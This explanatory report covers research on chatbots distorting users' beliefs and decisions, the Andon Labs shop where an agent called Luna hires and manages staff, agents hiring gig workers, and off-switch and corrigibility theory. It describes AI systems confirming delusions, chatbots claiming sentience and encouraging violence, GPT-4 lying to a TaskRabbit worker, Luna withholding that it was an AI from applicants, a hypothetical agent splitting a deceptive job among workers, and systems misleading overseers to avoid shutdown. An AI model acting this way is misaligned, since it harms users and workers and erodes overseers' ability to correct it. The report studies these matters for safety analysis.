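The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as requests for help with code. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each distortion and each amplifying factor in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

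The grader's instructions gave examples of each level of value judgement distortion potential. A mild case was a user who asked once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and a severe case was a user who asked more than 40 times in one conversation whether they were a good person.

Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the grader also looked for signs that it had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats.

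### Rates

The table gives approximate rates, mostly from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the grader looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
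| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample), and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). The grader found no actual value judgement distortion, but people whose values have shifted may not notice the change or mention it to the chatbot.

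Small percentages can still mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure because ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of the Claude conversations, so the daily number would be:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

The same method gives an estimate of about 300,000 conversations a day involving a severely vulnerable user. The calculation assumes that the other chatbot and its users behave like Claude and its users, but the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between companies.

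Rates of moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject. After relationships and lifestyle, the highest rates were in society and culture and in healthcare and wellness, at about 5% each. Software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, had a rate below 1%. This partly explains the low overall averages, which would understate the risk for someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about their marriage.

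### Confirmation, verdicts and scripts

When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with the user, and rarely by outright fabrication. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were targeting them, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, it affirmed that users were prophets or gods. The most common subject, though, was what another person was thinking or feeling. Most of these conversations escalated, as users built on each confirmation and came back for another.

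Users also asked Claude for moral verdicts, especially on their partners. Claude called partners narcissistic or abusive, told users to leave them, and in some disputes assigned each person a percentage of the blame. It can give a confident verdict after hearing only the user's side of a quarrel.

In cases of action distortion potential, Claude most often wrote complete scripts, as it did for the users who let it manage their courtship. In one group of about 50 cases, users regretted sending romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write. Several said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Some of the messages led to arguments, rejection or the user being blocked.

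Regret was much less common among people who had acted on false beliefs. In about 50 such cases, users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most still believed what Claude had confirmed, so a search for regret would miss nearly all of them.

A few users called Claude "Master" or a similar title, asked "may I" before basic decisions and said it knew better than they did. Others did not revere Claude but could not make small decisions alone, and one asked whether to shower or eat first. Most users with moderate or severe reliance had some functioning support from other people, but about a quarter had none.

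People who ask Claude for permission are hard to count because some of these conversations were roleplay. In others, the user had told Claude to call *them* master, and the grader mistakenly counted this as authority projection. Such errors may help explain why the table shows more severe than moderate cases of authority projection, while every other row shows the opposite.

### How reliable the rates are

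The researchers compared the grader's ratings with those of one human labeller on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This is reasonable agreement on a subjective question but a weak basis for estimating something rare.

The 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential amounts to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the grader had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, that would have produced about 1,100 false positives. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. The checks on *actual* distortion were weaker still, because the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test against.

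Other errors make the rates too low. In a separate test, the screening model threw out about 12% of the conversations in which the full grader found moderate or severe disempowerment potential. People who regret a message may also never return to the chatbot to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual distortion are probably a lower bound. That is plausible if false alarms are rare, but the checks were too small to settle whether they are.

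The study also counted conversations, not people. The 760 severe conversations in a million could come from 760 people who had one each or from 76 people who had ten each. When Anthropic limited a later sample of 1 million Claude conversations to unique users, about 639,000 remained, so repeat users are common. Because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, they could not tell whether someone who asked Claude to end a relationship for them went on to end it, or whether they asked a friend first.

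All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential, and the rates mostly rose with the severity of the factor. This fits the idea that lonely or distressed people are more at risk. But the same model rated both the factors and the potential from the same text, so it may have given high scores on everything to conversations that seemed troubling overall.

### Approval from users and from a preference model

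Users tended to like the conversations that the grader flagged. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. About 80% of all ratings were positive, and the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion.

Users rated conversations below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, but above average when they had come to believe something false. People can apparently recognise a message that doesn't sound like them more easily than a mistaken belief. A company that relied on ratings would therefore get some warning about scripted messages that users regretted, but none about delusions that the AI had confirmed. However, users were rating whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated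 a more careful reply.

The researchers then tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would correct the problem. They generated 360 conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from a chatbot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. The preference model picked the best of a small number of replies, then of a larger number. Its preferences have more influence when there are more replies to choose from, so if it penalised disempowering replies, their share should have dropped. The share hardly changed in either direction, so the preference model did not reliably penalise them.

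One of the test conversations suggests that the test may measure a chatbot's manner as much as its effect on people's judgement. A tired user who had not eaten and had a report due at 5 p.m. asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply told the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. Another also advised eating first, but added that the user knew their situation best and asked what sounded more doable. The preference model gave the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. The grader counted the first reply as disempowering, though it is hard to see what the user lost by getting that advice. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase such as "you know best".

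### The rise during 2025

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it.

A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the increase either, because rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more of them may have been in distress. It is also possible that only the mix of people giving feedback changed. As models improve, fewer people may have a reason to complain about broken code, so emotional conversations would make up more of the ratings even if they are no more common overall.

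Evidence from outside Anthropic makes it more likely that the increase is real. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people treat chatbots as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, this became more common between 2023 and 2026, especially among younger users. The researchers found similar trends in 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their own histories. Neither source depended on Claude's feedback buttons, but the researchers used language models to classify the prompts from both, and 52 volunteers are a small group.

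The donors were often unaware that they used chatbots this way, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. The label "oracle" may explain some of that unhappiness, since few people would like to be told they use a chatbot as one.

### Deference as a free choice

People often have good reason to defer. A patient who follows a doctor's advice without studying the research is acting sensibly, and someone who lets a chatbot decide what to do first on a busy afternoon may have more important things to think about. Anthropic says that users in the study asked for the verdicts and scripts Claude gave them and were not passively manipulated. It is not obvious that adults who choose to do this should be called disempowered.

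Sharma and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that deference is not in itself a problem or a sign of disempowerment, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority. They judge deference by whether it leaves people with false beliefs, values that are not their own or actions that do not fit their values. They add that the potential for harm is greatest where people have not given informed consent or lack safeguards, such as a doctor's ethical training and professional duty to respect the patient's autonomy.

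This answer works better for the definition than for the measurements. The definition excludes users who hand over a decision and are well served, but the grader could seldom assess how well the decision served the user, so it counted the handover itself. Some unknown share of the flagged conversations must involve people who got good advice and were right to take it.

The argument from free choice is also weaker for beliefs than for actions. Someone can knowingly let a chatbot write a message, but nobody knowingly agrees to be misinformed. A user who suspects a conspiracy and asks a chatbot "am I crazy?" has not agreed to be told falsely that the conspiracy is real.

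Whether people hand over decisions deliberately may matter more than how many they hand over. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Intentional use was one of the things associated with wellbeing. It may improve wellbeing, or people who are doing well may find it easier to be deliberate.

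### Conversations with delusional users

Sharma and colleagues saw a very large number of conversations but not what happened afterwards. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the messages whose model the researchers could identify came from chats with GPT-4o. They had a language model label every message for 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

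More than 70% of the chatbots' messages to these users showed signs of sycophancy, and 37.5% credited the user or their ideas with grand significance. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. All 19 came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the chat histories the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself within the next three messages.

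Some users became very protective of a persona. They devised rituals and coded messages to preserve its memory between conversations, and feared the company would erase it. One wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards. The researchers manually checked 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of them and encouraged it in 33.3%, though another passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

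These cases show how badly a conversation can go but, like the Reddit accounts that Lopez collected, they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. The researchers recruited people who reported harm, partly through a support group and journalists, and excluded histories without signs of delusion. The percentages are shares of messages rather than users, and some users sent far more messages than others. It is also unclear from the histories whether the chatbots caused the delusions or the users were already developing them.

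Newer models seem to respond better to the same users' messages. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of 18 users' conversations to current models and graded the new replies. Behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. That comparison exaggerates the progress because the researchers picked passages where the original chatbot had behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, its rate was 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline.

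Short tests also make models look safer than they are in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. The people in the 2026 chat histories had often been talking to their chatbots for months.

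## What happens when AI systems hire and manage people?

In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and falsely claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. AI agents now advertise jobs, interview applicants, approve leave and recommend dismissals. The best-documented case is a small shop in San Francisco, where the agent in charge has been a lax manager and enforced its own attendance rules only after its owner's staff stepped in. A company legally employs the shop's workers, but someone who accepts a single task from an agent online has much less protection and may not know who owns the agent or what the task is for.

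### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened Andon Market on 1 April 2026. It signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, and it keeps watch through security cameras. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's website, describes an agent that makes most daily decisions without human input and refers problems to "the Board", apparently its overseers at Andon Labs.

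The shop has made sales but no profit. Its bank balance fell to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The company does gain from the attention, and most of what outsiders know about Luna comes from logs it chose to publish. But those logs show that Luna needed repeated prompting, a detail that a company trying to sell autonomous managers would be unlikely to invent.

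### Recruitment and disclosure

Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It offered some applicants a job after one call. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always volunteer that it was an AI, and some applicants did not find out. When one applicant pointed out that the camera was off, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" The Next Web quoted Luna as explaining that disclosing this in the job listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role".

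Unlike GPT-4 in the TaskRabbit test, Luna answered truthfully when the subject came up. Its reason for staying silent is still troubling, because it implies that some people would have chosen differently if they had known. Anyone who got the job would soon find out who the manager was, but by then they might have turned down other work.

Luna was also easily satisfied with applicants. According to a summary of The Decoder's report by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agent later needed a replacement worker and considered a candidate who had changed jobs frequently, among other concerns. Luna took the job changes as a sign of broad experience. Andon Labs replayed the decision 21 times with various models, which recommended hiring the candidate every time. After staff brought up the problems with the previous employee, the models wanted to check references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

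Luna then failed to reach any of the candidate's referees, gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. So did 17 of the 21 replays. The candidate missed out only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one confirmed reference. The models could evidently recognise the risk when someone pointed it out, but most of them still went ahead.

### The dismissal

Luna wrote an employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that the employee, working alone one Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day, the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that there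 was no need to rush, and the employee clocked in at 11:08. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

The dismissal took several steps, and people at Andon Labs prompted most of them:

1. Staff asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook, which had dropped out of use. They also asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).
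2. Luna found the policy and proposed a documented verbal warning, since it could see no earlier formal step on file. It offered to go further if staff thought it had missed something.
3. Staff told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place.
4. Luna reviewed the record and recommended dismissal. It cited the lateness, misuse of the company card and ignored instructions, and gave a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.
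5. People at Andon Labs, the employee's legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that it would be best done in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026).

The AI system recommended the dismissal after its owner had raised the question and supplied a decisive fact. Andon Labs less accurately described this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a person. The wording of the question may also have mattered. Asking whether someone is really the right fit suggests that they aren't, and a model that tends to agree with people might agree with that too. Andon Labs could test this by giving a model the same record with a neutral question.

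The human review was also less independent than it sounds. The company approved a recommendation based on earlier conversations that its own staff had told Luna about. Published accounts disagree on who had warned the employee. Mint reports that Luna at first excused each late arrival and issued no warning, while The Next Web reports that it gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training. If The Next Web is right, Luna had lost track of its own warnings as well as its rules. An employee contesting the dismissal would need to know which account was true.

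Andon Labs then replayed the scenario on seven models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. More capable models chose dismissal more consistently. After someone on X predicted that GPT-4o would keep the employee, Andon Labs also tested that model, and it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

Three runs are too few to establish how firm a model's judgement is. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would do so in three runs out of three about a third of the time:

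0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

All the runs also concerned one employee with an unusually poor record, so they provide little evidence of how the models would treat someone who was late because of illness or a sick child. Managers differ more on such cases, and a mistake would be worse.

### A lenient manager

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Luna was lenient in other decisions too. According to TechFeed, Luna and Mona, an agent that runs a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm, together approved all 26 requests for leave and gave no warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". An employee interviewed by Pirate Wires said the job was the easiest he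 had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity".

Yet Luna could be abrupt. When the employee it later dismissed left the shop during a shift, it sent a message beginning "STOP, please do not leave" and told them to come back. A manager can respond to an empty shop as soon as it appears on camera, but can notice repeated lateness only by keeping and checking records. This fits Andon Labs' view that current agents follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge and acting unprompted.

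A manager that agrees to every request can also harm the people it manages. Luna approved seven-day working weeks that may have broken California labour law. An employee who asks for extra shifts may be glad to get them, but such laws exist partly because people short of money will agree to work too much.

Petersson doesn't expect the leniency to last. In an agency article that The Star republished, he warned that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". In the replays, the more capable models recommended dismissal more often, but this only weakly supports his warning, because enforcing a clear rule against someone who broke it 17 times is not ruthless.

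### Hiring by the task

Most people who work for an AI agent will probably never be its employees. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for single errands. People list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent connects to the site through an interface built for software and books someone or posts a paid task for people to apply to. The worker sends proof of the work, such as a photograph, and the agent pays, often in cryptocurrency.

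By the site's own count, hundreds of thousands of people soon registered, far more than there were tasks on offer. Registrations are a poor measure of work because signing up takes little effort and a person can open more than one account. Suppose that a site has 500,000 registered people and agents have paid for 5,000 completed tasks. Even if a different person did each task, only 1% of those registered have worked. Payment records checked by an outsider would measure the market much better than a counter on a home page.

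Upwork had the opposite imbalance, since few people there took the jobs that AI agents advertised. Neither site is evidence that many people already earn a living from AI clients.

When a task does go ahead, it can be ordinary. In another Andon Labs experiment, described by Progkids, an agent hired a gig worker, gave clear instructions and paid quickly, and the worker was satisfied. Having an AI coordinator made almost no difference, because this kind of gig work already involves little contact with a client.

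The experiment raised a question for Andon Labs about how much an agent should pay. If the minimum wage is $12 an hour, the market average $15 and a living wage $18, an agent told only to keep costs down has a reason to offer $12, while one told to be fair might offer $18. An owner who gives no instruction about pay is still making a choice, because the model will set a rate and the owner will pay it.

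### Control from owner to worker

An AI agent and a platform may be between the person who wants something done and the person who does it. Each of these parties has different information about the work.

| Position | What it can see | What it can change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The goal, and the agent's records if someone reads them | The agent's instructions, budget and access |
| Agent | The whole plan and every message to a worker | The tasks it offers, their wording and, within its budget, the pay |
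| Platform | Tasks, accounts and payments on its own site | Listings and accounts |
| Worker | One task and whatever the agent says about it | Their own part, by refusing it |

Owners have the most power, but they may not have time to use it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers the company's vending machine agents, says that staff could check almost every customer interaction by hand but could not read all the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another, so the company used other models to look for problems. In the shop, an automated system compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Such a check could easily miss the attendance problem if the attendance policy appeared only in a handbook that Luna had stopped consulting.

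Andon Labs' profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, says that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Yet the shop's employees depend on humans for their protection. Andon Labs employs them directly, guarantees their pay and reviews serious decisions. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." An ordinary business might use an agent to avoid the cost of such reviews, although EU law on platform work requires people to make some decisions, including dismissals.

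Employees at the shop have had little authority. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take cash, card or online payments. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken. If the agent alone can take payments, switching it off also stops the shop from trading, so an owner may hesitate to do it. Giving the employee a card reader and permission to use it would remove much of that problem.

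Legal responsibility is fairly clear at Andon Market because one company owns the agent, employs the workers and approved the dismissal. It is less clear when several companies are involved. *From Hire to Fire*, in the University of Miami Business Law Review, describes a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. A man over 40 applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's systems and got none. A court let his discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. That decision did not find that Workday discriminated, but it shows that a software supplier may be held legally responsible for decisions employers made with its product.

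A worker hired by an AI agent for an errand could be in a weaker position than a job applicant who knows whom to sue. If the agent's owner is anonymous and funds it with cryptocurrency, an unpaid or injured worker may know only an account name. A platform could reduce this problem by refusing any agent whose account isn't tied to a verified person or company.

### A job split into harmless parts

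Splitting a job between workers can hide its purpose from all of them. Suppose a café owner tells an agent to win customers from a nearby bakery, and the agent decides to make people think the bakery has closed. It hires three people and gives each of them part of the job.

| Task | What the worker sees | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph the bakery's door and opening hours | A shop front visible from the street | Someone is updating an online map |
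| Print a sign saying "Closed until further notice" | The text, with no address | A shop is shutting for repairs |
| Collect the sign and tape it to the bakery's door before opening time | The sign and the address | The baker is ill and needs help |

None of the three workers knows about the café or its instruction to the agent. The first two have almost no chance of spotting the deception, because nothing in their tasks is false or unusual. The third sees the sign and the door together and could ask whether the bakery had agreed. This worker has the best chance of catching the problem, but only if they have a reason to be suspicious and are willing to risk losing the fee.

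A worker's refusal doesn't necessarily stop the plan, because the agent can offer the task to someone else. If half the workers would refuse to put up the sign, the agent needs to ask only two people on average. Refusals become much more useful when the platform records the reason and holds the task until someone looks into it.

The platform could also compare tasks from the same account and notice that two of them involve the same door, but this would fail if the agent used a different site for each task. The owner or a separate monitoring system could avoid that problem by checking the agent's full plan before it posts anything. But the owner may approve of the deception, and the agent's written plan may leave out its purpose. The simplest safeguard is a rule that nobody may alter a business's premises without confirmation from that business. Nobody would then need to reconstruct the plan,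 because the business would certainly object when asked.

Human clients can divide up a dishonest job in the same way. An agent makes this easier because it can write hundreds of task descriptions, answer every worker's questions and replace anyone who drops out. It may also divide up the job without its owner knowing it is dishonest, as could have happened in the bakery example if the café owner had only asked for more customers.

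### A new client or a change in who sets the terms

On one view, all this is ordinary gig work with a new kind of client. Couriers and drivers already take jobs from an app without meeting the people who wrote its rules. The worker in Andon Labs' gig experiment barely noticed a difference. The shop's employees have a conventional employer, and the dismissal followed a written policy that many human managers would have enforced sooner.

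Another view is that the important change is in who sets the terms of people's work. Luna wrote the handbook, chose whom to interview and proposed the penalty for breaking its rules. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna updated the handbook after security footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour. The magazine also reports that Luna offered women $2 an hour less than a man it hired. With so few employees, the gap could have a cause other than sex, such as experience, but to find out, the women would need to see how Luna set the pay. De Stefano (2025) argues that automated management strengthens employers' powers by building them into processes that are hard to scrutinise or contest.

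The first view fits single errands well, provided the worker knows what the errand is for. The second fits ongoing jobs better, where an agent can keep changing the rules a worker has to follow. That view would matter more if one model managed many workplaces. Human managers differ in how they treat a late employee, and a worker who dislikes one can look for another. If a thousand shops used the same model, an update could make all of them stricter overnight, even if none changed its written rules. GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of runs, while the four other models did so every time, which suggests how large such a change could be.

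People can sometimes renegotiate an AI system's authority over them. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia and sometimes overruled human contributors. When contributors objected during its approval process, its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. The contributors could support one another and argue with the developers in public. A person hired by an AI agent for a single errand usually has no colleagues to consult, and may be able to complain only to the agent.

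## Can a system's influence over people weaken human control of the system?

Yes, because an off switch helps only if someone decides to press it, and an AI system can affect that decision. In a simple worked example, human oversight loses all its value once people let through half of the harmful actions. In the best-known real case, which is milder, users' protests delayed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT by six months but did not prevent it, and there is no evidence that the model sought their help. At present, overloaded overseers are probably a bigger problem than overseers whom an AI system has won over.

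### The off-switch game

In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot is considering an action and a human can switch the robot off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist this, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. The robot in the game instead aims to do whatever is best for the human, but only she knows the action's value to her, *U*.

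The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose that being off is worth 0 and that the action's value, *U*, is equally likely to be +10 or −20.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) | −5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who always judges rightly | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 | 5 |

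Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never does worse by waiting for a human who blocks the action exactly when it is bad, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out good or bad. If the robot already knew *U*, it would have nothing to learn from the human, and any chance that she might err would be a reason not to wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows that, when the human has limited powers of reasoning, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

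### Influence over the human's decision

The human in the game can make mistakes, but the robot never causes them, because the chance that she allows an action depends on how good the action is and how error-prone she is, and the robot can't change either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant the game to represent messier situations, including ones with deception, but it gives the robot no move for changing her mind. They do count every way of preventing a shutdown as acting immediately, so a robot that talked her out of pressing the switch would belong in the first row of the table.

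Now suppose that the robot's influence leads her to allow a bad action with probability *q*, while she still allows every good one. Waiting is then worth:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *q* × (−20) = 5 − 10*q*

| *q* | Value of waiting | Share of allowed actions that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.75 | −2.5 | 57% |
| 1 | −5 | 50% |

At *q* = 0.5, she would do just as well to leave the robot off permanently. At *q* = 1, she approves everything, and the result is the same as having no switch. The switch would still cut the power, so an inspector who tested only that would find nothing wrong.

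Few real systems propose a harmful action half the time, but rare disasters give nearly the same result. If 1% of actions are harmful and each of those has a value of −2,000, the value of waiting is 9.9 − 20*q*, which reaches zero just below *q* = 0.5. The overseer then sees 99 good requests for every bad one, which makes it easy to approve the bad one without looking closely.

A general formula from the paper shows where influence does its damage. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is:

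Δ = *σ*²*S* − |*μ*|*C*

Here *S* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Influence that makes her approve actions regardless of their value pushes *S* towards zero, which shrinks the only positive term.

The robot in the game has no reason to raise *q*, because its payoff is the same as the human's and falls as *q* rises. The danger comes from systems with other goals. If training rewards a system for winning approval, as training on ratings does, raising *q* from 0 to 1 doubles the system's successes in the example, from half of its requests to all of them. A sycophantic system could have the same effect without any goal concerning the switch, by assuring its overseer that everything looks fine.

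A person's decision about a system also depends on whether the system communicates honestly. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works with. The paper shows that the assistant can sometimes do better by not consulting her, even though she makes the best choice she can with what she knows. The assistant could tell her what it has seen, but her control would then depend on the quality of its report.

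### Systems that gain from misleading their programmers

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), published a year before the off-switch game, made honesty towards overseers a condition of control. The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system must at least tolerate being altered or shut down, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair or report broken safety measures, and any new systems it builds must be correctable. The ban on manipulation and deception protects the other requirements, since programmers who wrongly believe that all is well won't try to correct anything.

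To see why the ban is hard to build in, suppose developers give a system a reward of 10 for doing its task, or *c* for shutting down if they press a button. After an honest report, they press it half the time. A misleading report lowers the chance of a press to 10%, and alarming behaviour raises it to 90%, but either one reduces the task reward to 9.

| Behaviour | Expected reward | *c* = 5 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 15 |
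|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 5 + 0.5*c* | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Misleading report | 8.1 + 0.1*c* | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Alarming behaviour | 0.9 + 0.9*c* | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

If the reward for shutdown is too low, the system does best by misleading people so that they leave it running, and if the reward is too high, it does best by frightening them into pressing the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. In this example, honesty is the system's best strategy when the rewards for shutting down and continuing to run are equal, because the system then gains nothing by affecting the decision. But such a system is only indifferent to the button, and the researchers found no design that met all their requirements.

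Developers could instead penalize manipulation. Soares and colleagues object that a system that still gains from misleading people would have reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of manipulation doesn't cover. Similarly, in Williams and colleagues' booking task, filtering blocked a model's false claims, but the model then found a method that the filtering missed.

They also doubt that a system's uncertainty about its goals is enough. A system that must maximise people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what produces it, would study which drugs please people most and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Hadfield-Menell's robot avoids this because, when someone presses the switch, it treats that as evidence that its action was bad. The two sides therefore disagree about whether designers can get a system to interpret human decisions correctly,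 which is harder if the system can also influence those decisions.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown‑seeking AI*, propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that the proposal survives the objection that such systems would manipulate people into shutting them down. Too many shutdowns would be a safer failure than too few, unless a system did real harm to provoke one.

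All these arguments concern idealised agents that maximise a reward. There is less evidence from real AI agents, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 on a test in which an agent tried to persuade an outsider to accept a harmful change.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The off-switch game includes only one human, but a developer also has customers, whose loyalty to a model could make it harder to switch off. GPT-4o is the best test of this so far. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how attached some people were to particular models.

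The restored service differed slightly from the old one. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, 190 days after the first attempt. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth. It wrote that newer models now offered more of that warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

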